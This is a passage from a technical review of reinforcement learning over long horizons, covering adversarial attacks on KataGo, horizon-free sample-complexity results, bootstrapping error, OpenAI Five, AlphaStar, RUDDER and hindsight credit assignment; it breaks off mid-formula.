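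Self-play offers little chance to correct this. Both sides use the same network, so if one fails to detect that a ring is in danger, the other will probably miss the chance to capture it. Pollack and Blair mention a proof that suitable self-play leads to optimal play in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But such proofs assume that the learner keeps returning to every possible position, and no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of the positions in Go.

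### Attempts at a fix

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new opponents against each. The first was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written ring positions. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 with 0.08% of games, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The second was nine rounds in which an opponent learned a new attack and KataGo then learned to beat it. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

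Each defense worked against the original attack most or all of the time, but none held up against new opponents. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI. KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulations per move.

| Defense | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
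| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | ring, from a separate opponent | 512 | 81% |
| | ring, from the same separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

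More search usually helped, and in one case it nearly stopped the attack. But search relies on the same value function, and 65,536 simulations per move weren't enough to make up for that function's errors. The attacks also took fairly little computation. The separate opponent in the second experiment used less than 5% as much as the program it beat.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones when the superko rule prevents KataGo from capturing one back. The network had trained under superko and had an input that marked the moves the rule forbids. Superko guarantees that games end, but it also created an unusual kind of position that the network handled badly.

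The transformer experiment rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents of its own strength and style may explore too little. An equal opponent keeps the results informative but may not expose weaknesses that a different opponent would.

The network's design and its training data both seem to matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24% for the mixed one. Both networks learned from a million human games, not self-play, so self-play can't be the only source of the weakness, and human games probably contain few such rings too.

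The improvement is limited. The mixed network's mean squared error in judging the ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but calling every position even would give an error of 1 if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, as in AlphaZero. Ju and colleagues also tested the network only on existing games, not against opponents trained to beat it, and such opponents defeated the defenses in the table.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. Using many more attacks needs a way to find them with less computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

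## Does learning get harder simply because an episode is longer?

Length by itself adds less difficulty than one might expect. Longer episodes are usually harder because they contain more separate choices to learn, or because the learner has to pass its estimates back through more steps.

### A combination lock

Long episodes look hopeless in the example of a combination lock, where the learner makes H choices in a row with two options each and only one sequence opens the lock. Choosing at random succeeds about once in 2^H attempts, which is about one in a million when H is 20, as in the first section, and one in a trillion when H is 40. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved that no deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect, is harder than this. With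 A actions per step, about A^H/2 episodes are always enough for an even chance of finding the best policy, and some environments require that many from any learner.

This is a problem of exploration, not of credit assignment: once the lock opens, the learner only has to repeat what it just did.

Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct choice. A learner that listens for the click wastes at most one attempt per step, so it opens a 20-step lock by its 21st attempt and a 40-step lock by its 41st. The episodes are as long as before and the reward still comes only at the end. (A learner that keeps choosing at random gets no benefit from the clicks and still needs about a million attempts.)

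With 20 steps, the clicking lock has about 20 states, one for each number of correct choices so far. The silent lock has about a million, because the learner knows only which buttons it has pressed. Any difference between two histories might matter, so each history is a separate state.

### Bounds that don't grow with length

In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) asked whether a learner necessarily needs more episodes as the episode length H grows, if the numbers of states S and actions A stay the same. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they limited the total reward in an episode to 1, so that a win is worth the same however long the game is. Much of the earlier theory had instead limited each step's reward to 1/H, which excludes games whose whole reward comes at the end. They conjectured that the number of episodes would have to grow with H.

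The conjecture was wrong. Zhang, Ji and Du (*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, 2020) credit the first disproof to Wang and colleagues, whose method needs a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of H but takes exponential time to run. Zhang, Ji and Du found a much faster method that also needs fewer episodes. Li, Wang and Yang (*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) then removed the dependence on H altogether, but introduced an exponential dependence on the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, 2022) removed that exponential dependence, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, 2026) reduced the main term to the theoretical minimum.

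The table gives the number of episodes each method needs to come within ε of the best policy's average reward, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Episodes | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2018 | SAH/ε² | proportional |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none |
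| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | none |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none |
| Minimum for any method | SA/ε² | none |

The minimum in the last row is the same as for tasks with a single decision per episode. So if S and A are fixed and the required precision is high enough, a task with a million decisions per episode takes roughly as many episodes to learn as a task with one.

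The other terms can still be enormous. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is 2,000 but S⁸A³/ε is 8 billion. The 2020 bound is far smaller for this task, and its logarithm adds little, since log H only doubles when H goes from a thousand to a million.

These results are possible because a small environment has only S × A combinations of state and action to learn about, and a longer episode visits them more often. Once the learner knows where each action leads, it can calculate the values by working backwards from the reward, so it doesn't have to compare its win rates with and without each move, as a learner using uniform credit does.

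One obstacle to removing H completely was that the value of a state depends on how many steps are left, which gives H different value functions to estimate. Zhou and colleagues used the fact that extra time never lowers the best achievable value when rewards can't be negative. As the steps run out, every state's value can only fall or stay the same. Rounded down to multiples of ε, the H value functions therefore include at most 1 + S/ε different ones, or 101 in the example with 10 states. (Plain rounding turned out to be too crude for the full proof, so they round values near the average differently.)

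### What the theorems assume

All the methods in the table rely on the environment working the same way at every step. If the effects of actions change from step to step, there are H times as many effects to learn, so the number of episodes needed grows with H.

The methods also have to recognize a state when they return to it. For a language-model agent, the state is roughly all the text so far, which almost never recurs exactly. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as the number of histories does in the silent lock, so a bound of SA/ε² also grows exponentially, even though H doesn't appear in it.

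Neural networks get around this by generalizing from similar states, but generalization has much weaker guarantees. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proved that the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with H even when the learner starts with a good set of features for describing states.

No comparable theory exists for language-model agents. Zhang points out that the noise in their training updates depends on the baseline and on how the actions in an episode are related, so no single length-based multiplier applies to every task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks for such agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict their reliability.

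### The effective horizon

Most deep reinforcement learning programs (those that use neural networks) explore by adding some randomness to their actions. In the worst case this works no better than choosing at random on the lock, yet the programs often succeed. To find out when, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state and transition in 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 based on levels from the Procgen benchmark, and 33 small grid worlds. The largest had tens of millions of states, and episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for 5 million steps. PPO adjusts a policy with the help of a critic, and DQN is a form of Q-learning.

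In about two-thirds of the environments, a learner could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if all later actions were random. The three-move game has this property, since strong moves win more often even when later moves are random. PPO found the best policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

Sometimes the learner needs to look a little further ahead. It can try every sequence of k actions, finish the episode m times at random after each one, and choose the action that begins the best sequence. There are A^k sequences, so the number of random finishes for each decision is

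A^k · m = A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy, where A is the number of available actions, k is the number of steps looked ahead, and m is the number of times the episode is then finished with random actions. With A = 2, k = 1 and m = 16, the value is 1 + log₂ 16 = 5.

In the silent lock, random finishes almost never succeed, so the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. In the earlier fifty-move game, where every move is worth one percentage point, the effective horizon is only about 16, and in a thousand-move version it is about 25. The thousand-move version still needs about 20 million random finishes for each option, but trying every sequence of a thousand moves would take 2^1,000 episodes.

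Delaying rewards does not by itself change the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues compared a task that gives one point immediately for each correct action with the same task when all the points arrive at the end. Finishing an episode with random actions gives the same total rewards in both versions, so their effective horizons are the same.

The effective horizon predicted the results much better than episode length. Among the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps PPO needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the bound based on the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound based on length (a perfect ranking would score 1). The effective-horizon bound also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed, compared with 63% for the length-based bound and 61% for always guessing success. In a 50-step version of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case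 bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both algorithms solved the game in under 1.5 million steps.

These environments were deterministic and fairly short, so they provide little evidence about episodes of thousands of steps. The researchers could only compare learning curves on full-length Atari games, which have too many states to list. Their simple method of finishing episodes with random actions beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the theory to environments that involve chance. The measure also doesn't account for generalization, and calculating it requires a full table of states, so a developer can't use it to judge a new task in advance.

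The finishes don't have to be random, either. Starting from a policy that already plays reasonably well can shorten the effective horizon a great deal. If the policy makes each correct choice in the silent lock 90% of the time instead of 50%, it opens a 20-step lock about one time in eight, but it still opens a 200-step lock less than one time in a billion.

### A total score or a single pass

Delayed rewards are harmless in that example because the final total counts every correct action. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also proved that, when learning from recorded episodes, any method designed for a reward at each step can use totals instead, and the extra data required grows only polynomially with H.

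Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how the number of episodes needed grows with episode length H. In their model, each step earns up to one point, but the learner sees only a noisy total for the episode. It needs about H⁴/ε² episodes, one factor of H more than if it saw every reward, and no method can do better. If the total is rescaled so that it never exceeds 1, the number becomes H²/ε². Doubling the length then quadruples the number of episodes, as it did for uniform credit in the fifty-move game. Every step in the model has its own states, so an episode that is twice as long also has twice as many choices to get right.

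Learning is much harder when, as with the silent lock, the result is positive only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie proved that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H recorded episodes, even if the environment is deterministic and the record covers the good actions well.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tasks with only two steps in which learning from the final result takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step-by-step rewards. The difficulty in these tasks comes from the formula that relates the actions to the reward, rather than from the length of the episode.

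Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a different problem, in which each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, its initial strength is Δ², and the learner sees n results, then it can judge a step from the final results only if the number of steps remaining is below about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

In one of Emadi's examples, a factory makes semiconductor wafers in 50 stages and tests 10,000 of them at the end. With η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, the limit is 47 stages, so the first few stages are too far from the final test. Doubling the number of wafers raises the limit by only about four stages. With η = 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, so the final test is enough for all 50.

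When the signal from early steps has nearly vanished, good and bad choices there lead to almost the same results, so a wrong choice does little to reduce the learner's chance of winning. The lost signal matters more to someone who wants to know whether each step was valid. The effects of a mistake also don't always fade. A chess player who loses the queen on move 10 will usually still be missing it on move 40.

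### Discounting

With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps away has a weight of γ^k. The weights for all future steps add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

so practitioners treat 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps the learner looks ahead. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, but one 1,000 steps away has a weight of only about 0.00004.

If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps and the only reward comes at the end, discounting doesn't change which first action is best, but it makes the difference between actions almost impossible to detect. With γ = 0.99, a certain win is worth 0.00004 at the start and a certain loss is worth 0, and a neural network's estimates can easily be off by more than that. When rewards come at different times, discounting can also change what the learner prefers. With the same γ, a reward of 0.01 after 500 steps is worth more than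 a reward of 1 after 1,000.

Raising γ to 0.999 gives the reward 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.37, but errors can then build up over a longer stretch of the episode.

### How bootstrapping errors add up

In TD learning, only the last prediction of an episode has the real result as its target, and the network learns it with a small error. The prediction one step earlier has that slightly wrong value as its target and adds an error of its own, and so on back to the start. This takes many updates, and the network keeps changing in the meantime, so early predictions may be trained toward out-of-date values of later ones.

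Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, a fixed sequence of states with a known value at the end. If e_t is the remaining gap between the prediction at step t and its target, then

error in the value at step t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

Suppose a typical gap is 0.01. If the gaps are random and unrelated, they partly cancel, and the error at the start is about 0.01 × √H, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 10,000. If they all have the same sign, the error reaches 1 after only 100 steps. An error of 1 makes the estimate useless when values range from 0 to 1. The training loss doesn't reveal this error because it measures the individual gaps, not their sum.

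The gaps are likely to fall mostly in one direction because Q-learning trains towards the value of the action that looks best. Jeon and Lee (2026) point out in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that this is often an action whose value the network has overestimated.

Discounting limits how much error accumulates, since each step back multiplies the inherited error by γ. With γ = 0.99, the error mostly stops growing after a few hundred steps, but the discounted value of the final outcome also shrinks over that distance.

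Another remedy is to bootstrap less often. An n-step target uses what actually happened over the next n steps and only then relies on a prediction, which cuts the number of links in the chain from H to H/n. The catch is that the recorded actions may have been bad. Xu and colleagues estimate the squared error at the start as

(H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

where L is the average squared gap and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions compared with the policy the learner is evaluating. Take 1,000 steps and a typical gap of 0.01. One-step targets give an error of about 0.32. With n = 64 the error drops to 0.04 if the recorded actions were as good as the policy's own. If each of them cost just 0.001 on average, the second term alone produces an error of 0.98.

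AlphaGo Zero had no such chain, because its value targets were final results. This was workable because it trained only on its own recent games, so little of its training data was badly out of date.

### Testing length with a billion steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would overcome the problem. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed record and can't try anything new. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving a smaller and a larger button puzzle with the arm, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The reward showed only whether the robot had reached its goal. They recorded up to a billion steps for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

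None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. More data often stopped helping well before the success rate approached 100%. Enlarging one method's network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. The same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same kind of recording script.

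Moving more cubes takes more steps, but it also involves more possible arrangements, so these failures don't isolate the effect of length. Park and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, using a combination lock in which a correct choice moves the learner forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start, with a penalty of 1 for every step until it finishes. The recorded data covered every state and both actions evenly, so the learner didn't need to explore. They trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

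As the locks got longer, one-step DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. The gaps between predictions and their targets were about the same size in both, but one-step DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A longer lock has more answers to memorize, but these were the same for both versions. The versions differed in the number of links in the chain, up to 4,096 for one-step DQN and 64 for the 64-step version. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

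Multi-step targets also improved results on many of the robot tasks with the same network. The cubes needed a second change, with one policy choosing an intermediate goal and another choosing the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues argue that a policy for distant goals is hard to learn even when the values are perfect, because the right action can depend on the layout of the whole environment. Their method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of values and the reach of each policy. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master all of them.

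Offline learning is a hard test for bootstrapping because an overestimate of an action's value may go uncorrected. In online training, the program can try the action in new episodes and lower the estimate if the results are bad. The experiments show that long chains can ruin value learning despite ample data, but they may overstate how often this happens in online training.

### Shortening the chain

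Later work confirms that one-step targets are a problem on the longest of these tasks. On the giant maze, *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that one-step TD solved none of the five test tasks, and that results with multi-step targets stopped improving at n = 4 and then got worse as n increased. Its own method treats the return from a recorded stretch as a minimum for the value estimate, since the best policy should do at least as well. This raised the success rate to 75.7%.

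Xu and colleagues choose the length of each target separately. Their program extends a target along the record only while its critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Most of the resulting targets still covered only one or a few steps, but the method outperformed both one-step and fixed multi-step targets because it selected which stretches of the record to rely on.

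Jeon and Lee instead cut a recorded path in half repeatedly, learn the values of the shortest pieces first, and combine them. If a path from s to g passes through a midpoint w, the discounted values multiply:

V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g)

A path of 4,096 steps then takes 12 rounds of combining instead of a chain of 4,096 predictions. The program also needs a second training rule to join pieces of different paths, because the recorded route may not be the shortest. On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, the program scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

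This kind of splitting has so far worked for reaching a specified state in a deterministic environment. *Transitive RL* (2025), an earlier method of this type, leaves open whether it can give unbiased values when chance is involved, or handle rewards for anything other than reaching a goal.

Shortening the horizon can also discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs simple deterministic tasks in which a learner trained only on fixed-length segments can't tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. Accurate values may not be enough either, as Park and colleagues suspected. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that policies become less sensitive to which goal they are given as the goal gets further away.

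## What has worked when the reward comes thousands of steps late?

In 2019, two programs reached the top level of human play in video games that last thousands of decisions. Both trained with critics and TD errors and used no tree search, but neither learned from the final result alone.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described DeepMind's AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II, where each player builds an economy and an army. Both games hide most of what the opponent is doing.

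| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | about 45 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Decisions per game | about 20,000 | thousands |
| Reward | final result and 20 hand-set rewards | final result and rewards for following human strategies |
| Discounting | look-ahead raised from 450 to 6,300 steps | none |
| Human games | only to vary which items heroes buy | 971,000 |
| Training | 10 months | 44 days |
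| Result | beat the world champions 2–0 | ranked above 99.8% of players |

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's developers made credit assignment easier by adding rewards for events that players generally agree are good. Each hero received 5 points for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. Heroes are so powerful late in a game that these rewards come much faster, so the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, the reward for a barracks was about 1.3 points.

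A hero kept the reward for gaining gold even if it later lost the gold. The rewards therefore didn't cancel out, as rewards for changes in a position's value would, and the program could in principle have collected them even when doing so made it less likely to win. Berner and colleagues found that their first choice of rewards worked fairly well anyway.

Having five heroes on a team also makes it harder to tell whose action helped. Early in training, each hero kept most of the reward for its own actions, which made the signal less noisy. The developers gradually increased the shared portion until the whole team split every reward equally.

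Discounting made the intermediate rewards even more important. With the initial look-ahead of 1 minute, a win at the end of a 45-minute game had a weight of about 10⁻²⁰ at the start. With the final look-ahead of 14 minutes, the weight was still only 4%. Lengthening the look-ahead of an already skilled version from 3 minutes to between 6 and 12 minutes raised its win rate, though with diminishing gains, so the program could use rewards thousands of steps away.

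Nearly all of that credit had to pass through the critic. OpenAI Five used generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, which uses rewards from the actual game for roughly 20 steps, or less than three seconds, before relying mostly on the critic's estimates. Credit from 6,300 steps away therefore had to pass through about 300 of these 20-step stretches in a row. The offline experiments with long chains suggest that this should work poorly, but OpenAI Five kept playing new games, which could correct the critic's mistakes.

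An early version of the program finished each game before learning from it. By then the data could be several hours old, and the policy had changed thousands of times since the opening moves. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting updates were often "useless or destructive". The final system sent off data every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and used the critic to estimate how the rest of the game would go. Even a few extra minutes of delay slowed training significantly.

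They also trained a smaller version on wins and losses alone, with a look-ahead of one hour. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. The smaller version reached 155, well above a hand-written program that scored about 100 and could beat beginners. However, it needed much more play than an otherwise similar run with the intermediate rewards. It coordinated fights well near the end of the game but played less effectively at the beginning, as expected if credit weakens as it passes back to earlier actions. Because the run was small, it doesn't show how good the program would have become after ten months.

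Another part of OpenAI Five provides better evidence that a final result can train predictions made thousands of steps earlier. The network had an extra output that predicted the winner. For each 256-step segment, the training target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment, or the actual result if the game was over. Information about the result therefore had to pass back through nearly 80 segments to reach the opening, yet the predictions became reasonably accurate. In the first game against the champions, the predicted chance of winning fell when OpenAI Five lost several heroes at about 5 minutes, and rose to 95% after it killed three enemy heroes at about 18 minutes. However, this output benefited from features that the network had learned mostly from the other rewards.

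All this took about 45,000 years of self-play, according to OpenAI (2019). At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly half a billion games, compared with 29 million in AlphaGo Zero's longest run.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so a win counted as much at the first decision as at the last. Training for each agent lasted 44 days and processed about 50,000 steps per second, or about 190 billion in total, using each step twice.

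A critic that receives only one player's view has to average over everything the opponent might be hiding. AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's view during training, which was fair because the program doesn't use the critic when it plays a real match. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, the average win rate was 82% with the extra information and 22% without it.

AlphaStar also based its target for each action on what actually happened in the game for as long as the later actions seemed at least as good as the policy's average. At the first action that seemed worse, it switched to the critic's prediction, so a later mistake didn't count against the earlier action. Adding this rule raised the win rate in the same kind of test from 73% to 82%.

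The program depended heavily on human games. It first learned to imitate players from the top 22%, and imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues then measured the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment on one map.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
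| Same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent scores 418, so the program that started from nothing was very weak. Even after imitation, reinforcement learning gained only 84 points until the developers added the penalty.

Vinyals and colleagues blame these results mostly on exploration, not on learning from a final outcome. Suppose a program fights well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, and random changes are very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile. The human data kept the program trying such strategies. With sensible strategies to learn from, a critic trained mainly on wins and losses was enough to take the program from the top 16% of players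 to roughly the top 0.2%.

### Paying out the result early

Both programs passed value back through every part of the game. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) analyzed why this gets harder as the delay grows and proposed an alternative.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" proved that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct a wrong value can grow exponentially with the delay. In simple cases, whether it does depends on the learning rate. Suppose a learner repeatedly walks along the same chain of states, with a reward of 1 at the end and all values starting at 0. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, a state 1,000 steps before the reward gets halfway to the correct value after about 10,000 walks, and doubling the distance doubles the number of walks. But if the learner sets each value to the average of all its past targets, the early zeros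 stay in the average. A state 10 steps before the reward then needs roughly 10,000 walks to get halfway, and one 20 steps before it needs about 200 million.

Monte Carlo estimates use the actual result, so they don't have this problem. However, the later a noisy reward comes, the more estimates it disturbs. If each state can follow from either of two earlier states, a noisy reward that comes 20 steps late disturbs the estimates for about a million states.

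RUDDER replaces the final reward with a reward at each step. It trains an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, to predict the final result from everything that has happened so far. The reward for an action is the change in this prediction:

new reward for action t = g_t − g_{t−1}

Here g_t is the prediction after action t. In the three-move game, if the predictions were correct, each move's reward would be its advantage. At the end, the program adds whatever is left over, which in the lost game is the −0.2 of bad luck. This keeps the total reward equivalent to the original result, so the best policy remains the best even if the network predicts badly.

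These rewards resemble TD errors, but RUDDER trains its predictions on the results of completed episodes instead of on later predictions, so errors don't accumulate through a long chain of predictions. If the predictions are right, no action changes the expected rewards that come after its own, so the learner only has to average the immediate reward for each action. The LSTM's memory also helps, because it tends to keep the prediction steady until the LSTM stores something new. An ordinary value network evaluates each state separately, and any random change in its estimates would become a false reward.

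The last state may reveal the result by itself. For example, a network can tell who won a chess game from the final position without learning which earlier moves mattered. To discourage this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive states.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to defeat other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If it starts by moving up and then right, it loses 50 points at once and gains 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 points at once and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't affect the reward, but a learner that can't connect the 150 points to the first two moves will choose the wrong start. RUDDER learned this task far faster than TD methods and several forms of reward shaping, which adds hints to the original rewards. In another task, its advantage grew with the delay, but the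 longest delay was only about 30 steps.

The Atari results were less decisive. Across 52 games, RUDDER learned faster than PPO in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29, splits that could easily occur by chance. RUDDER did much better in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where the researchers gave the reward only at the end of an episode of about 200 frames, RUDDER credited the actions that steered the ball into the pins. But its LSTM processed at most 500 frames at a time, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with very long sequences and can produce false rewards. The experiments therefore don't show that RUDDER works over thousands of steps.

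Later methods simplified the idea. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one group directly learns a reward for each action so that the rewards add up to the episode's result. Another method reduces computation by sampling steps at random. A third uses uniform credit, giving every action an equal share of the result.

### Using the agent's memory

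If an agent remembers an early event when it is about to earn a reward, that event may deserve credit. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) based temporal value transport on this idea in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. Their agent stores a record of each step and can retrieve old records when it chooses an action. If it strongly retrieves the record of step 50 while at step 900, the program adds the value predicted at step 900 directly to the reward for step 50, skipping the steps in between.

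In one test of value transport, the agent had to find a colored square, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then choose the matching color. Finding the square earned no immediate reward, and the apples added unrelated rewards before the final choice. The agent learned to look for the square with value transport but not without it.

The weakness is that an event gets credit because the agent remembers it, whether or not it caused the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that the added rewards may change which policy is best.

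Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, trained a network to predict each reward as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier state. When the agent reaches a state that usually contributes to later rewards, it immediately receives the predicted contribution as a "synthetic return". Ordinary TD learning then only has to assign credit over the few steps leading to that state.

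The synthetic returns rose sharply just after the actions that mattered, and the method solved several tasks on which TD learning alone failed. Its best-known result is on the Atari game Skiing, in which the player steers between gates but is penalized for missed gates only at the bottom of the hill. The method solved the game 25 times faster than the best published agent. However, a state can receive credit just because it tends to come before a reward. A simple sum also can't represent two events that are useful only together, such as finding a key and reaching the door it opens.

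Remembering an early event and learning which early action to take are different problems. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) separated them with T-shaped mazes in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. In one version, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the far end, so it only has to remember the direction. In the other, it must first take a detour to learn the direction, and it is rewarded for doing so only at the end.

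Transformers could remember information for as long as 1,500 steps, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. A transformer can use an early observation when it chooses a later action, but the reinforcement learning algorithm still has to learn from the final reward that seeking out the observation was worthwhile.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Another approach starts from the outcome and asks how likely it is that the agent took a particular action earlier. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared that probability with the policy's usual probability of taking the action:

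hindsight ratio = P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

The numerator is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. If the ratio is above 1, the action made s′ more likely. If the ratio is 1, the action had no effect on the chance of reaching s′, even if it came just before the reward.

In the three-move game, a learner that chooses moves by coin flip plays the strong opening half the time, but 70% of its wins begin with that opening. Dividing each opening's share of wins by how often it is played gives 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for the strong opening and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the weak one. Subtracting 1 gives credits of +0.4 and −0.4. The learner can apply both credits after every win, so even a win with the weak opening makes the strong opening more likely.

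This makes the updates much less noisy. The best baseline in the earlier calculation reduced the variance to 0.84. With correct hindsight ratios, each win contributes +0.8 and each loss contributes 0, so the average is still 0.4 but the variance is only 0.16.

But the learner has to know the ratios. When the only outcome is a win or a loss, the ratio for a win equals Q(s,a)/V(s) by Bayes' rule, so learning it is about as hard as learning the action values. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) explains that a network can learn the hindsight probabilities by supervised learning from pairs of earlier and later states, but lists learning them from limited data as an open question. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) treats estimating the ratio as the main practical obstacle.

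Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their hindsight method on small problems. In one, the agent could take either a shortcut to the goal or a step along a longer path at each state. The method helped most when the policy usually took the longer path, since those episodes also provided information about the shortcut.

The original method has a more basic problem when states are very detailed. Suppose the final state of the three-move game shows which moves the learner played. Given that state, the probability of a strong opening is 1 or 0, so the ratio is 2 or 0. A win then contributes +2 if the learner played the strong opening and −2 if it played the weak one. These are the same updates as REINFORCE without a baseline, so the variance returns to 1.84.

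Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), proved that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The transcript of a language-model agent is an obvious example, because it records every action. (Hindsight methods for these agents therefore need a different way to describe the outcome.)

Their solution, counterfactual contribution analysis, uses the reward itself as the outcome, or a description of the object that produced it:

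w(s,a,u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

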